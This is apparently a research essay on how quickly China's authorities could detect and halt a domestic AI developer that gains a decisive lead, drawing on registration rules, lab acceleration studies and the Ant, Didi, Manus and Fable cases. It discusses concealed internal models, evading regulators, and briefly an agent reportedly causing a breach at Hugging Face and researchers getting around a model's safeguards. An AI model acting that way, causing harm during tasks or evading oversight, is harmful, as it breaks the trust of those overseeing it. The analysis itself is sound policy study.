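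How fast a company's own models improve is a more direct measure. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week study in which a small METR team examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees between August and October 2026. The team found that, on well-defined tasks, Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as before. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration, which would make it an early sign of the software feedback loop. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year.

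The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other laboratories' models. Even a true doubling would not produce a decisive lead quickly. If a company started level with a rival and progressed twice as fast, after six months it would be six months of ordinary progress ahead. On METR's trend for closed models, the length of tasks that models can complete slightly more than doubles in that time. The danger would come if the company's pace kept rising and its rival's did not.

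### How long leads have lasted

So far, no developer has kept a capability to itself for long. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, finds that open models matched GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, 16 months after OpenAI offered it to developers, and matched GPT-4o in seven months. By Raschka's count, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind the best public closed model when it came out in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November.

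These figures make the Chinese developers look closer than they usually are, because each was measured on the day of a release. The leader keeps releasing models while the follower's latest model ages. In the 29 days after Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's lag grew from 64 days to 93. An official who checked only on release days would see only the smallest gaps.

It isn't clear whether the gap is shrinking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that it peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and had fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1, only a month after that supposed peak. The choice of tests can evidently reverse the conclusion. On Epoch AI's index, the average gap in 2026 was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

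Hacking matters most for a company hoping to disable its government's networks, and Chinese models trail further there. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranks Z.ai's GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models, at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. If a Chinese company used such a model against the security services, American companies would already have had the same skills for half a year, and defenders would have had time to study them.

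### Close rivals at home

Chinese developers have repeatedly overtaken one another. *Open Language Models* (Lambert 2026) lists the most important open-weight releases. In 2025, R1 came out in January, Alibaba's Qwen3 in April, MiniMax-M1 in June, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 in July. In 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5 in February and GLM-5.2 in June, Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. By December, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro had the highest overall score, though Z.ai was still ahead on Barry's hacking index.

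The lead among them therefore seems to last weeks or a few months, depending on the skill. At the closed models' pace, the length of tasks an AI can do grows by only about 13% in a month and by less than 50% in three months. These advantages are much smaller than the eightfold or 15-fold lead that could open late in a fast takeoff.

Close rivals make a decisive lead less likely because the authorities could use the runner-up's AI. Competitors also have a motive to watch the leader closely and complain to officials about it, and they understand the technology better than most regulators do.

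But part of the closeness comes from shared knowledge. Chinese developers read the same papers, study each other's published weights and can imitate the same American models. A company that kept an important discovery secret would deprive its rivals of the help that usually lets them catch up. The released models would still look evenly matched, because the company's best model would not be among them.

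Competition also gives every company a reason to hurry and to hide its best methods. With ten developers near the frontier, a jump could begin at any of them, so officials would have more companies to watch than if one national champion were far ahead.

On balance, close rivals are a strong protection against a lead that builds up over years. They protect much less against a fast takeoff, in which a three-month head start could be decisive. In that case, rivals would mainly help the party-state by informing on the leader and supplying replacement AI. Both depend on officials learning of the jump while the replacement is still good enough.

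### What the public models conceal

Outsiders looking only at public models could have missed Anthropic's acceleration. Epoch AI finds that the best public score on its index has risen linearly, at 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models in September 2024. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that one could argue from public models alone that progress had not sped up, apart from one step with Mythos. The acceleration is clear once Anthropic's unreleased models are included, with an estimated pace about 1.9 times the earlier one.

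Specialists who study the subject full time were surprised too. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A ministry that relied on published benchmarks would probably have predicted the acceleration no better.

Access helped outside experts assess Anthropic's models, but they still needed months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had on 15 July may have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from those models was low. It published the review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. A government that learned of a threshold this late could miss the entire three-month surge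 at the end of Gan's example.

A government might hear about a jump sooner than the public, and Chinese officials could demand records that METR had to request, but some of the difficulty was in interpreting the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says much of the confidential material had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A Chinese company would have the same commercial reason to limit what it recorded or shared.

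Developers may also be slow to discover what their own systems are doing. In July 2026, OpenAI reportedly took days to learn that its own agent had caused a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An official stationed inside a developer can report only what the staff have noticed, unless they can test the models independently. Detection lag can therefore begin with a period when nobody inside or outside the company knows that a jump has started.

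### What registration reveals

China requires developers to register many of their AI services, which gives the authorities information that most governments don't have. The registration system began with the rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. According to Singer and Sheehan, CAC officials learned from running the system which information was useful and which interventions were technically possible, and then adapted it for generative AI.

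The current rules, the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The filing identifies the company and the service, and the assessment mostly covers training data and prohibited content. Regulators can also inspect a provider and require it to explain its training data and algorithms.

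Companies therefore register when they are preparing to sell something. This can give officials a little advance notice if a company releases each model as soon as it is ready, but none if it keeps its best model to itself. The measures expressly exclude companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

Suppose a developer finishes a powerful model in January and uses it only for its own research. The register still shows only the company's older products, and the company complies fully with the measures. In July it decides to sell a weaker version and begins the filing process. Officials first see paperwork about the weaker version six months after the jump, and nothing on the form gives them reason to ask about the stronger one.

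The narrow scope was deliberate. The CAC's draft of April 2023 was much stricter and covered research and development as well as public services. According to Singer and Sheehan, scholars published objections and large companies, particularly Baidu, quietly lobbied for changes. The final version in July reflected many of their suggestions. China was then trying to catch up with ChatGPT, and officials were willing to give up some control for faster progress.

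Chinese officials could widen the rules again, and they don't need a filing rule to visit a company and ask questions. But they would have to know which company to visit and what to ask. A register of internal models would help only if it recorded how much the models were speeding up research, not just their names and content tests.

### Indirect signs of a jump

Officials who can't see a model might still notice what a company buys, whom it employs and what it publishes. The timings below are rough judgments about a typical case.

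| Sign | When officials might see it | What it would leave unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Months or years before a jump | What the company will use the chips for |
| Electricity use | When a new data centre starts up | Whether the chips are serving customers or doing research |
| Hiring | Months before, if a large project needs new staff | Whether AI is doing work that would once have needed more people |
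| Scientific papers | Usually after the company has its result | Which methods the company has kept back |
| Released weights | At the end of any internal period | Whether a stronger model remains inside |

The earliest signs of a jump are the least specific. DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, built a cluster of about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips years before R1. Officials could have known of the purchase, which was unusual for a fund. But the fund used AI for trading, and many companies that bought large numbers of chips never produced a frontier model.

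Electricity use would have revealed even less. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, according to its technical report. At about 700 watts each, plus an allowance for servers and cooling, they would have drawn roughly three megawatts, about as much as a medium-sized factory. A grid company would have no reason to report such a customer. A training run for a 2026 frontier model needs far more power, but a software jump on chips a company already runs need not increase its power use.

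A company that starts a software feedback loop would probably move chips it already has from customers to its own agents. Udinmwen reports that coding agents for the heaviest users among AI researchers cost up to $23,000 a day. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, suggests that AI companies may run their systems with roughly 10,000 times as much computing as an ordinary customer gets. Diverting that much computing could leave customers with slower service, higher prices or tighter limits, and officials might hear complaints within weeks. But a popular new product would have the same effects.

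Hiring figures could be misleading. A company whose AI did more of the research might recruit fewer engineers, which would look to a labour bureau like a sign of difficulty. Departures could be more informative, particularly if senior staff left for a rival and talked about their work.

A Chinese official might also infer that a developer's work had become secret if the developer had always published its methods and suddenly stopped. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov made this inference about nuclear fission in 1942, when he noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on it, and he wrote to Stalin. The inference works only for companies with a record of openness, and commercial caution is a more common reason to stop publishing than a secret breakthrough.

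Released weights are the best evidence because officials can download the model and test it themselves. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks 324 open models, but only 23 of them beat every earlier one, so officials would have to pick out the few that mattered. They would still learn nothing about what the developers had not released.

These signs would be more useful in combination. A company that bought no new chips, cut its customers' usage and stopped publishing would deserve a visit, even though each fact alone has an innocent explanation. But someone would have to combine information from the grid operator, the tax office, the commerce ministry and the company's customers, for dozens of developers.

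### DeepSeek's R1 as a test of detection

DeepSeek's release of R1 on 20 January 2025 is the nearest thing to a real test of whether Chinese leaders would notice a jump. The conditions favoured noticing it, because DeepSeek had been publishing its progress for more than a year. It released the weights of V2 in May 2024, let the public try an early version of its reasoning model in November, and released V3 in December. SemiAnalysis scored V3 at 94.1 on a composite of four benchmarks, against 95.5 for GPT-4o, so anyone comparing the two models could see a month before R1 that DeepSeek was a serious developer.

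At least some senior officials had already noticed DeepSeek. On the day of R1's release, state television showed the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, at a meeting where Premier Li Qiang asked experts and business people for their views on the government's annual work report. The invitation must have gone out before R1 attracted attention, so somebody in or near the premier's office already thought Liang worth hearing, although that doesn't mean they knew what R1 could do.

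The evidence that leaders were surprised comes mostly from their later behaviour. Singer and Sheehan describe a new confidence after the release, with leaders inviting prominent AI developers to high-level Party meetings, encouraging local governments to use AI in critical infrastructure, and promising to improve the country's AI laws. This is weaker evidence than a leaked memo or an official's own account. Leaders might have expected a good model and been surprised only by the reaction abroad.

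Both readings fit a government that knew about the company but had underestimated it. Knowing about the company doesn't end the detection lag, which lasts until the government learns of the jump itself. If the premier's guest list marks when the government learned of it, detection took about eight months from V2, or two months from the preview of the reasoning model. If the government learned of it only through the worldwide attention in late January, detection took slightly longer. The real lag was longer than either estimate, because DeepSeek must have been working on the model before previewing it.

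A delay of a few months did not weaken state control in this case. R1 was 130 days behind the American frontier by Raschka's measure, and it did not make DeepSeek harder to coerce. Officials have become more attentive since, so they would probably notice another jump at DeepSeek sooner. They may not be as quick to notice one at a company they have never thought of as an AI developer.

R1 was easy to notice because DeepSeek chose to publish it. If the company had kept both R1 and the preview for its own use, its latest public model would have been V3, which one index placed almost ten months behind the American frontier.

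## The record of how fast Chinese authorities have acted

Chinese authorities have never had to take control of a company with a decisive AI lead, so evidence about their speed has to come from other cases. In some, they confronted a company: the payments firm Ant Group, the ride-hailing firm Didi or the AI start-up Manus. In others, they responded to a new AI capability with rules, meetings or travel controls. Each case has a triggering event from which to count the days until officials first gave notice, first took binding action and finished.

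The triggers were public, so these counts leave out most of the detection lag and mainly measure how long the authorities took to decide and act.

### Ant Group

Ant runs Alipay, one of China's two dominant payment apps, and by 2020 it also arranged consumer loans on a very large scale. It planned to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020 and raise about $34 billion, which would have been the largest listing ever. On 24 October its founder, Jack Ma, gave a speech in Shanghai accusing Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops and regulators of stifling innovation.

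Four financial regulators summoned Ma and two Ant executives on 2 November, nine days after the speech. The Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing the next day, and the Hong Kong listing was halted as a result. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Xi Jinping had made the decision personally.

Restructuring Ant took far longer. Regulators gave the company a list of demands in December 2020 and told it in April 2021 to become a financial holding company supervised by the central bank. Ma gave up control in January 2023, when his share of the voting rights fell from more than 50% to about 6%. On 7 July 2023, 986 days after the speech, regulators fined Ant 7.12 billion yuan (just under $1 billion) and said it had corrected most of its main problems.

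Ant's listing was suspended only ten days after Ma's speech, but regulators had worried about the company's lending for years. On the day they summoned Ma, they also published draft rules for online lenders, which they had presumably started writing before the speech. They could also stop the listing easily, because it could not go ahead without the exchange. Even so, they acted very late. The securities regulator had cleared the Shanghai listing only three days before Ma spoke.

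Regulators can punish a company much faster than they can restructure it. They opened an antitrust investigation into Alibaba, Ant's affiliate, on 24 December 2020 and fined it 18.2 billion yuan 107 days later.

### Didi

Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, listed in New York on 30 June 2021 and raised $4.4 billion. On 2 July the CAC, the internet regulator, announced a cybersecurity review and barred the company from registering new users. Two days later it ordered app stores to remove Didi's main app. On 16 July officials from seven agencies, including the police and the Ministry of State Security, moved into the company to carry out the review.

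The visit to Didi is probably the closest precedent for a raid on an AI developer. Seven agencies with separate chains of command had people inside the company 16 days after its listing. But Didi let them in, and they had come to inspect data, which is easier than taking over a system and running it.

The CAC fined Didi 8.03 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) on 21 July 2022, 386 days after the listing. Didi had left the New York exchange the month before, and it could not register new users again until January 2023. Existing users could book rides throughout.

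Officials acted quickly after the listing, but they had failed to prevent it. Didi had published its prospectus on 10 June 2021, and the Wall Street Journal reported that the CAC had suggested a delay weeks before the listing. Didi went ahead. The authorities could recover from this failure because selling shares in New York did not weaken them at home, and they got the company off the exchange within a year. They could not recover in the same way if they missed the moment when an AI lead became decisive.

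### Manus

Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the internet and writing reports. According to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026), the start-up behind it had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until the summer of 2025, when it became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China. Meta then bought the start-up for a reported $2 billion. Manus gave the date of the purchase as 29 December 2025.

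On 8 January 2026 the Ministry of Commerce announced that it would work with other agencies to assess whether Meta's purchase of Manus complied with rules on export controls, technology transfers and outbound investment, according to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026). In March the authorities barred Manus co-founders Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao from leaving China, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026).

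On 27 April, 119 days after the purchase, China's planning agency, the NDRC, prohibited the acquisition of Manus and ordered the parties to unwind it. The one-sentence order gave no reasons. O'Melveny, a law firm, notes that it referred to the Manus "project" without naming a legal entity, which suggests that officials were looking past the Singapore registration to the Chinese business behind it.

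Inexperience may explain some of the delay. Zhou (2026) writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* that the ban was probably the first publicly reported one on a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector under investment-review measures that took effect in 2021. Officials would probably issue a second order of this kind faster.

Separating the companies took several more months. At the beginning of June, Manus and its staff lost access to Meta's internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026) reports that the founders were by then seeking $1 billion to buy their company back. On 11 August Manus told its users that it was becoming independent again and would delete data that some of them had generated since the purchase.

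That announcement came 225 days after the purchase, and the separation may have continued afterward. In late September, the Taiwanese journalist 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, still described Meta as gradually undoing the acquisition.

### ChatGPT and the 2023 rules

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Nikkei reported on 22 February 2023 that Chinese regulators had told Tencent and Ant not to offer access to it. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April and the final version on 13 July. The rules took effect on 15 August, 258 days after ChatGPT's release.

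That is slow compared with the halting of Ant's listing but quick for new regulation. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. The CAC had a head start because it had been regulating algorithms since 2022. It issued rules on synthetic content, which also applied to AI-written text, five days before ChatGPT appeared. Those rules took effect in January 2023, so officials already had some legal power over chatbots while they wrote the new ones.

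Chinese regulators had little reason to rush their rules on generative AI. The leading chatbot, ChatGPT, was American, and Baidu did not present its own, Ernie Bot, until March 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China took 258 days from ChatGPT's release to put the rules into effect, but it was regulating a new industry in which Chinese companies were still catching up. It would presumably have responded faster to an emergency at one of those companies.

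### Mythos and the talks on advanced models

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. By early July Chinese officials had been talking to companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai for about a month about limiting overseas access to China's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

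The Ministry of Commerce led the meetings, which NDRC officials also attended. Officials considered restricting unreleased models, limiting who could fund AI start-ups and making leaks of AI technology a national security offence. In early July they had not decided whether to impose any restrictions or how broad they would be. A draft list of export controls followed in October, about six months after Anthropic disclosed Mythos.

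If Mythos was the trigger, officials took roughly two months to begin the talks. Two sources for The Straits Times report said the authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use the model against China. But other events came closer to the talks. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* mentions reports in early June that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. On 12 June the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's best models. If either event prompted the talks, officials reacted within days or weeks.

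The discussion of unreleased models matters because China's registration system covers only services for the public. But an export restriction would not necessarily require a company to report a model it used only in China. The restriction would help officials detect such models only if they also required companies to disclose which models they had.

Officials might also draw the wrong lesson from a jump in AI capabilities abroad. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, Li (2026) responds to Mythos from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Chinese state think tank. Li attributes the concentration of power in a few technology companies to American policy and presents China's institutions as a better model. Li's main conclusion is that China needs independent technology. An official who agreed would help Chinese developers catch up, which would do nothing to restrain a Chinese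 developer that got too far ahead.

### Travel approvals for AI staff

Controls on AI researchers' travel grew in several steps. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and about six weeks later the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Osawa and Liu found in *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* that DeepSeek's own executives had barred some research staff from travelling abroad freely.

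Some engineers at private companies already had to report trips abroad, though they did not necessarily need permission. By 26 May 2026, some founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before travelling, according to ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026). The authorities chose people for their importance to the country, so a junior researcher could need approval when a more senior manager did not.

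In July the State Council, China's cabinet, published new exit rules, which took effect on 15 September. The rules let officials stop people who have broken technology import and export regulations from leaving the country (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. 黃 adds that no evidence links this extension directly to Manus.

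The controls took up to 16 months after R1 to become a requirement for approval, and they were still expanding after 20 months. R1 is only a plausible starting point, because a policy that tightens gradually has no single trigger. The authorities can stop particular people much sooner, as they did with the founders of Manus.

### The lags compared

All the lags in this table run from the trigger.

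| Case and trigger | First official notice | First binding act | Completed outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant: Ma's speech | 9 days (summons) | 10 days (listing suspended) | 986 days (fine, with most problems corrected) |
| Didi: New York listing | 2 days (review announced) | 2 days (new registrations barred) | 386 days (fine) |
| Manus: Meta's purchase | 10 days (review announced) | 2 to 3 months (exit bans); 119 days (order to unwind) | 225 days (return to independence announced) |
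| ChatGPT: release | 84 days (reported instructions to companies) | 225 days (final rules published) | 258 days (rules in force) |
| Mythos: disclosure | About 2 months (talks with companies) | Only a draft, after about 6 months | None yet |
| Travel approvals: release of R1 | About 6 weeks (advice against US travel) | Up to 16 months (approval required) | Still expanding after 20 months |

With Ant and Didi, the authorities took only days to impose a halt but a year or more to conclude each case. Rules took months even when officials moved quickly. These cases suggest that the party-state can stop a visible transaction in days but needs months or years to restructure a company or regulate an industry.

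Manus is an exception, and the case shows that visibility alone doesn't make the authorities act quickly. The purchase was public, and officials announced their interest within ten days, but the order took almost four months.

In the Ant and Didi cases, Chinese authorities could cut off something the company needed. A Chinese stock exchange could refuse to list Ant, and app stores in China could remove Didi's app almost immediately. But Manus was already in Singapore and Meta had already bought it, and no Chinese body supplied anything the two companies needed to continue merging. The founders were easier to reach, and officials stopped them from leaving China well before issuing the order against the deal.

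By this reasoning, an AI developer in China should be easy to halt, because it needs constant electricity and network connections, and state-owned companies supply most of both. Officials could cut the power to a data centre as quickly as they removed Didi's app, but they would need to know which data centre the developer was using. A large developer may have several, and it may also rent computing from cloud companies or use chips abroad.

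To gain time, the order would also have to stop the research itself. Didi kept carrying passengers for more than a year after officials first acted. Similarly, a ban on releasing a new model would leave internal deployment untouched, and it might even speed up research by freeing chips that would otherwise have served customers.

If they did, slow completion might not matter much. In the earlier example of an 18.5-month window, officials who learned of the jump after 15 months had three and a half months left, or about 106 days. A halt as quick as Ant's would take ten of those days. An order that took as long as the one on Manus would come 13 days too late, and an outcome as slow as Manus's return to independence about four months too late. A quick halt could give officials as long as they needed for the remaining steps, but only if it held.

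### What completion would mean for an AI company

Regulators could tell when their actions against Ant and Didi were complete by checking records of fines, licences and shareholdings. An AI company's most valuable assets, its models and the people who know how to build and run them, are harder to take over.

A trained model is a set of files, and DeepSeek's V3, at roughly 700 gigabytes, fits on a single portable drive. Officials who seized a copy would have the model, but so would anyone with another copy. A hidden copy is of little use without chips to run it on, so to keep the company from using one, officials would have to find and control all the computers available to it, including any outside China.

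Knowledge is even harder to recover. When Meta announced the purchase of Manus, it described the two teams as already "deeply integrated", according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Meta cut Manus's staff off from its data systems about five months later. The companies could separate their accounts and delete customer data, but Meta's engineers could not unlearn whatever Manus's engineers had taught them. If Manus had been a frontier developer with a secret training method, an order that came after 119 days might have returned the company to its founders but left Meta knowing the method.

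Exit bans can keep researchers in the country, but they can't make them work well. The Cairo Review argues that a nationalised laboratory could fall behind if it lost its best researchers or experimented more slowly, even with privileged access to state computing. The party-state might accept this if it only wanted to stop the company. It would be a serious problem if officials wanted to use the model themselves or had inherited a system that only its developers understood.

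How long the state would take to complete its reaction depends on what it is trying to do. It could prevent a company from using its AI within hours if it found and shut down all the computers. Taking over the AI and running it might require months of cooperation from the staff, and officials would also need to check that nobody had altered the model to resist them. None of the first binding acts in the table gave the state that kind of control, so none would have completed the reaction.

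### An American order in June 2026

The clearest example of a government halting a frontier model comes from the United States. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against misuse. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, two days later that Amazon researchers had found a way around those safeguards.

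The US government acted the following day, Friday 12 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take Fable and Mythos down. A formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The directive barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, and they were offline by about 10 p.m.

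The decision thus took about a day, and the company had nine hours between the phone call and the shutdown. Accounts differ on how much warning it had beforehand. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no sign that it saw a threat before the ultimatum. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model.

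As with Ant, the groundwork had begun earlier, and officials were already considering action when Amazon's warning reached them. The NSA had been pressing for emergency controls before Fable's release, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. Officials were also unhappy that Anthropic had given more organisations access to Mythos than they had approved. They suspected that a group linked to China had used the model, a person familiar with the matter told Albergotti (2026) in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*.

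Much of the speed came from Anthropic's compliance. The company called the order a misunderstanding and disputed the evidence, but obeyed within five hours of receiving it. The government did not take the models' weights, and the order did not bar Anthropic's American employees from using the models in their own research. Fable came back online on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

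The halt came about a day after Amazon's warning, compared with two days for Didi and ten for Ant, so a government can stop a company quickly without China's political system. But the government first had to learn of the problem, and in this case it relied on another company that could test a product already on sale.

### What the known cases leave out

These cases are on record because a public event prompted a public response from the authorities. If an official telephones a founder and the founder gives way that afternoon, nobody outside learns how long it took, so the party-state may often act faster than the table suggests. But the table also omits anything companies did that officials never noticed, and those failures would have the longest lags.

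The companies also gave in. Ma stayed out of public view for almost three months, and Ant promised to do as regulators asked. Didi ignored an informal suggestion but obeyed formal orders. Even Meta, which has its headquarters and most of its staff outside China, gave up a $2 billion purchase. A company close to a decisive lead would have more to gain from resisting and better means of doing so. It could send copies of its model abroad, falsify its records or use its AI to watch for signs of an investigation. A few weeks of obstruction made little difference to Didi's fine, but a similar delay could decide the outcome if the authorities had only three months left to act.

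The authorities would probably act faster in an emergency than the longest lags suggest. Regulators surely did not need 986 days to restructure Ant. They had little reason to hurry, and a sudden break-up could have disrupted payments for hundreds of millions of people. Officials who believed they were about to lose control of a company would accept far more damage.

The same allowance can't be made for detection, which these cases barely test. If detection took about 60 days, the most favourable estimate for DeepSeek's R1, and a halt then came as quickly as Ant's, the total would be about 70 days.

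## Institutional research on why the party-state reacts slowly, then suddenly

Financial regulators worried about Ant's lending for years, then stopped its listing within ten days of a speech. Scholars have found similar long delays followed by sudden action in Chinese pollution control and public health. They disagree about whether the delays happen because agencies are bargaining with each other or because leaders don't know about the problem. A leader can end the bargaining with an order, but has no reason to give one without knowing about the problem.

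### Bargaining between agencies

Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg set out the oldest of these explanations in *Policy Making in China* (1988). They interviewed officials and studied large energy projects, including offshore oil and the Three Gorges Dam. They found that ministries and provinces shared authority below the top leaders. Bodies of equal rank could not give each other orders, so a project moved forward only when enough of them agreed. Scholars came to call this system "fragmented authoritarianism". The dam is an extreme case. Chinese leaders were discussing it in the 1950s, but the national legislature did not approve it until 1992.

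This account predicts a long decision lag. On AI, the CAC, the NDRC, the commerce ministry and the security services could all claim a role, and none can command the others. Detection could also suffer if each agency held part of the evidence and didn't share it.

Companies can exploit these divisions. Angela Huyue Zhang's *Agility Over Stability* (2022) describes how Ant called itself a technology company to avoid financial rules and appealed to the differing interests of government departments. An AI developer could similarly present itself to the NDRC as a source of growth and to the Ministry of State Security as a defence against American hacking.

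The theory may overstate the delay in an emergency. Lieberthal and Oksenberg studied projects that needed years of funding and cooperation from many bodies, whereas one agency may be able to halt a company alone. Power has also become more centralised since 1988, and the sociologist Xueguang Zhou, whom Zhang cites, sees an accelerating trend towards centralisation since 2010. The multi-agency review of Manus took almost four months and fits the theory's account of bargaining much better than the suspension of Ant's listing, which Xi reportedly decided himself.

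### Late information and overreaction

Zhang thinks the main delay comes earlier, before the leaders know enough to decide. In her model, they have great power but little specialised knowledge, so they delegate to regulators. The regulators' careers depend on their superiors, so while the leadership is promoting an industry, they avoid enforcement that might harm it and are slow to report problems. Xi's anti-corruption campaign, which began in 2012, has made officials even more afraid to take the initiative. Companies also lobby for leniency, and censorship muffles public complaints.

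A problem grows until nobody can hide it. The leaders then mobilise the whole bureaucracy, and agencies that had held back compete to look tough. These agencies tend to go too far because courts rarely restrain them.

Most of Zhang's evidence comes from the internet industry. In her account, Jack Ma's speech challenged the regulators so publicly that they could no longer withhold what they knew about Ant. The campaign that followed spread to social media, online shopping, ride-hailing and food delivery, and the antitrust authority fined Alibaba and Meituan a combined $3.3 billion. The crackdown cost technology companies more than $1 trillion in market value, according to The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*. In 2022 Zhang thought the campaign had restored some balance between innovation and regulation, but in that later interview she saw few benefits, if any.

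Besides the internet crackdown, Angela Huyue Zhang counts the end of the zero-COVID policy among China's abrupt reversals (*Angela Huyue Zhang argues that lasting Chinese prosperity depends not on boosting demand*). She has since recast her model as a "dynamic pyramid", and in Tech Policy Press' *How China regulates tech* she describes its three features as hierarchy, volatility and fragility.

Zhang's model predicts that detection will take longest, since that lag includes any time that regulators know about a problem and keep quiet.

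Her model also suggests that leaders would find it unusually hard to learn about an AI model that a company uses only for its own research. Drivers, merchants and delivery workers complained about the internet platforms enough that leaders eventually heard them, but an internal AI model has no customers to complain about it. Employees and competitors could still alert leaders, but employees may own shares, which would give them a reason to stay quiet, and competitors may know very little about the model.

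In an AI emergency, overreaction could speed up the response, because many agencies would act at once. But if they cracked down on every developer, they would also weaken the runner-up, whose AI the state might need against the leader. The prospect of a crackdown could also discourage early reports. A Hangzhou official who expects one alarming memo to make seven agencies crack down on the city's best company has a good reason to wait for more evidence.

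Zhang built the model largely to explain the internet crackdown, so the crackdown is not an independent test of it. Leaders may also have known about the platforms' abuses and tolerated them for the sake of growth. In that case, the long delay came from their choice not to act, and better reporting would have changed little.

### Enforcement by campaign

A third group of researchers studies campaigns, in which officials concentrate people and money on one target for a limited time and then go back to normal. In a well-known example, authorities closed factories and kept cars off the roads when Beijing hosted the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in November 2014. Residents named the clear skies "APEC blue", but the smog returned after the summit.

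Denise van der Kamp describes a harsher version in *Clean Air at What Cost?* (2022). Local governments closed or demolished factories with little regard for whether each one had obeyed the pollution rules. She argues that central leaders use this blunt approach because they do not trust local officials to enforce detailed standards, and they can easily check whether a factory is shut.

AI enforcement follows some of the same pattern. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, cites a 2025 report that found campaign-style enforcement by the CAC and the science ministry to be "selective and uneven". In April 2025 the CAC announced a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI, whose targets included face-swapping tools and unlabelled synthetic content. Officials can find and count such targets, but they could not count unreported models inside companies.

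Research on campaigns predicts a long wait before a problem becomes a political priority, followed by very fast execution. Most of the wait is time spent deciding to act. With pollution, for example, officials usually know where the factories are. A blunt campaign might even be useful against an AI company, since cutting power to every large data centre in a province requires little technical judgment. The danger would be ending the campaign before the state controlled the model and the computers.

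| Account | Source of the delay | Lag it expects to dominate | Execution after an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragmented authoritarianism | Agencies of equal rank must agree | Decision | Slow if several agencies must cooperate |
| Zhang's model | Regulators do not tell the leaders | Detection | Fast, but likely to go too far |
| Campaign enforcement | The problem is not yet a political priority | Decision | Very fast, but hard to sustain |

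Zhang's account seems the best guide to how the party-state would react to a jump in AI capability that a company keeps internal, but it may be too optimistic. The regulators she describes knew about Ant and held back, whereas they might not even know about an internal model.

### The first weeks of COVID-19

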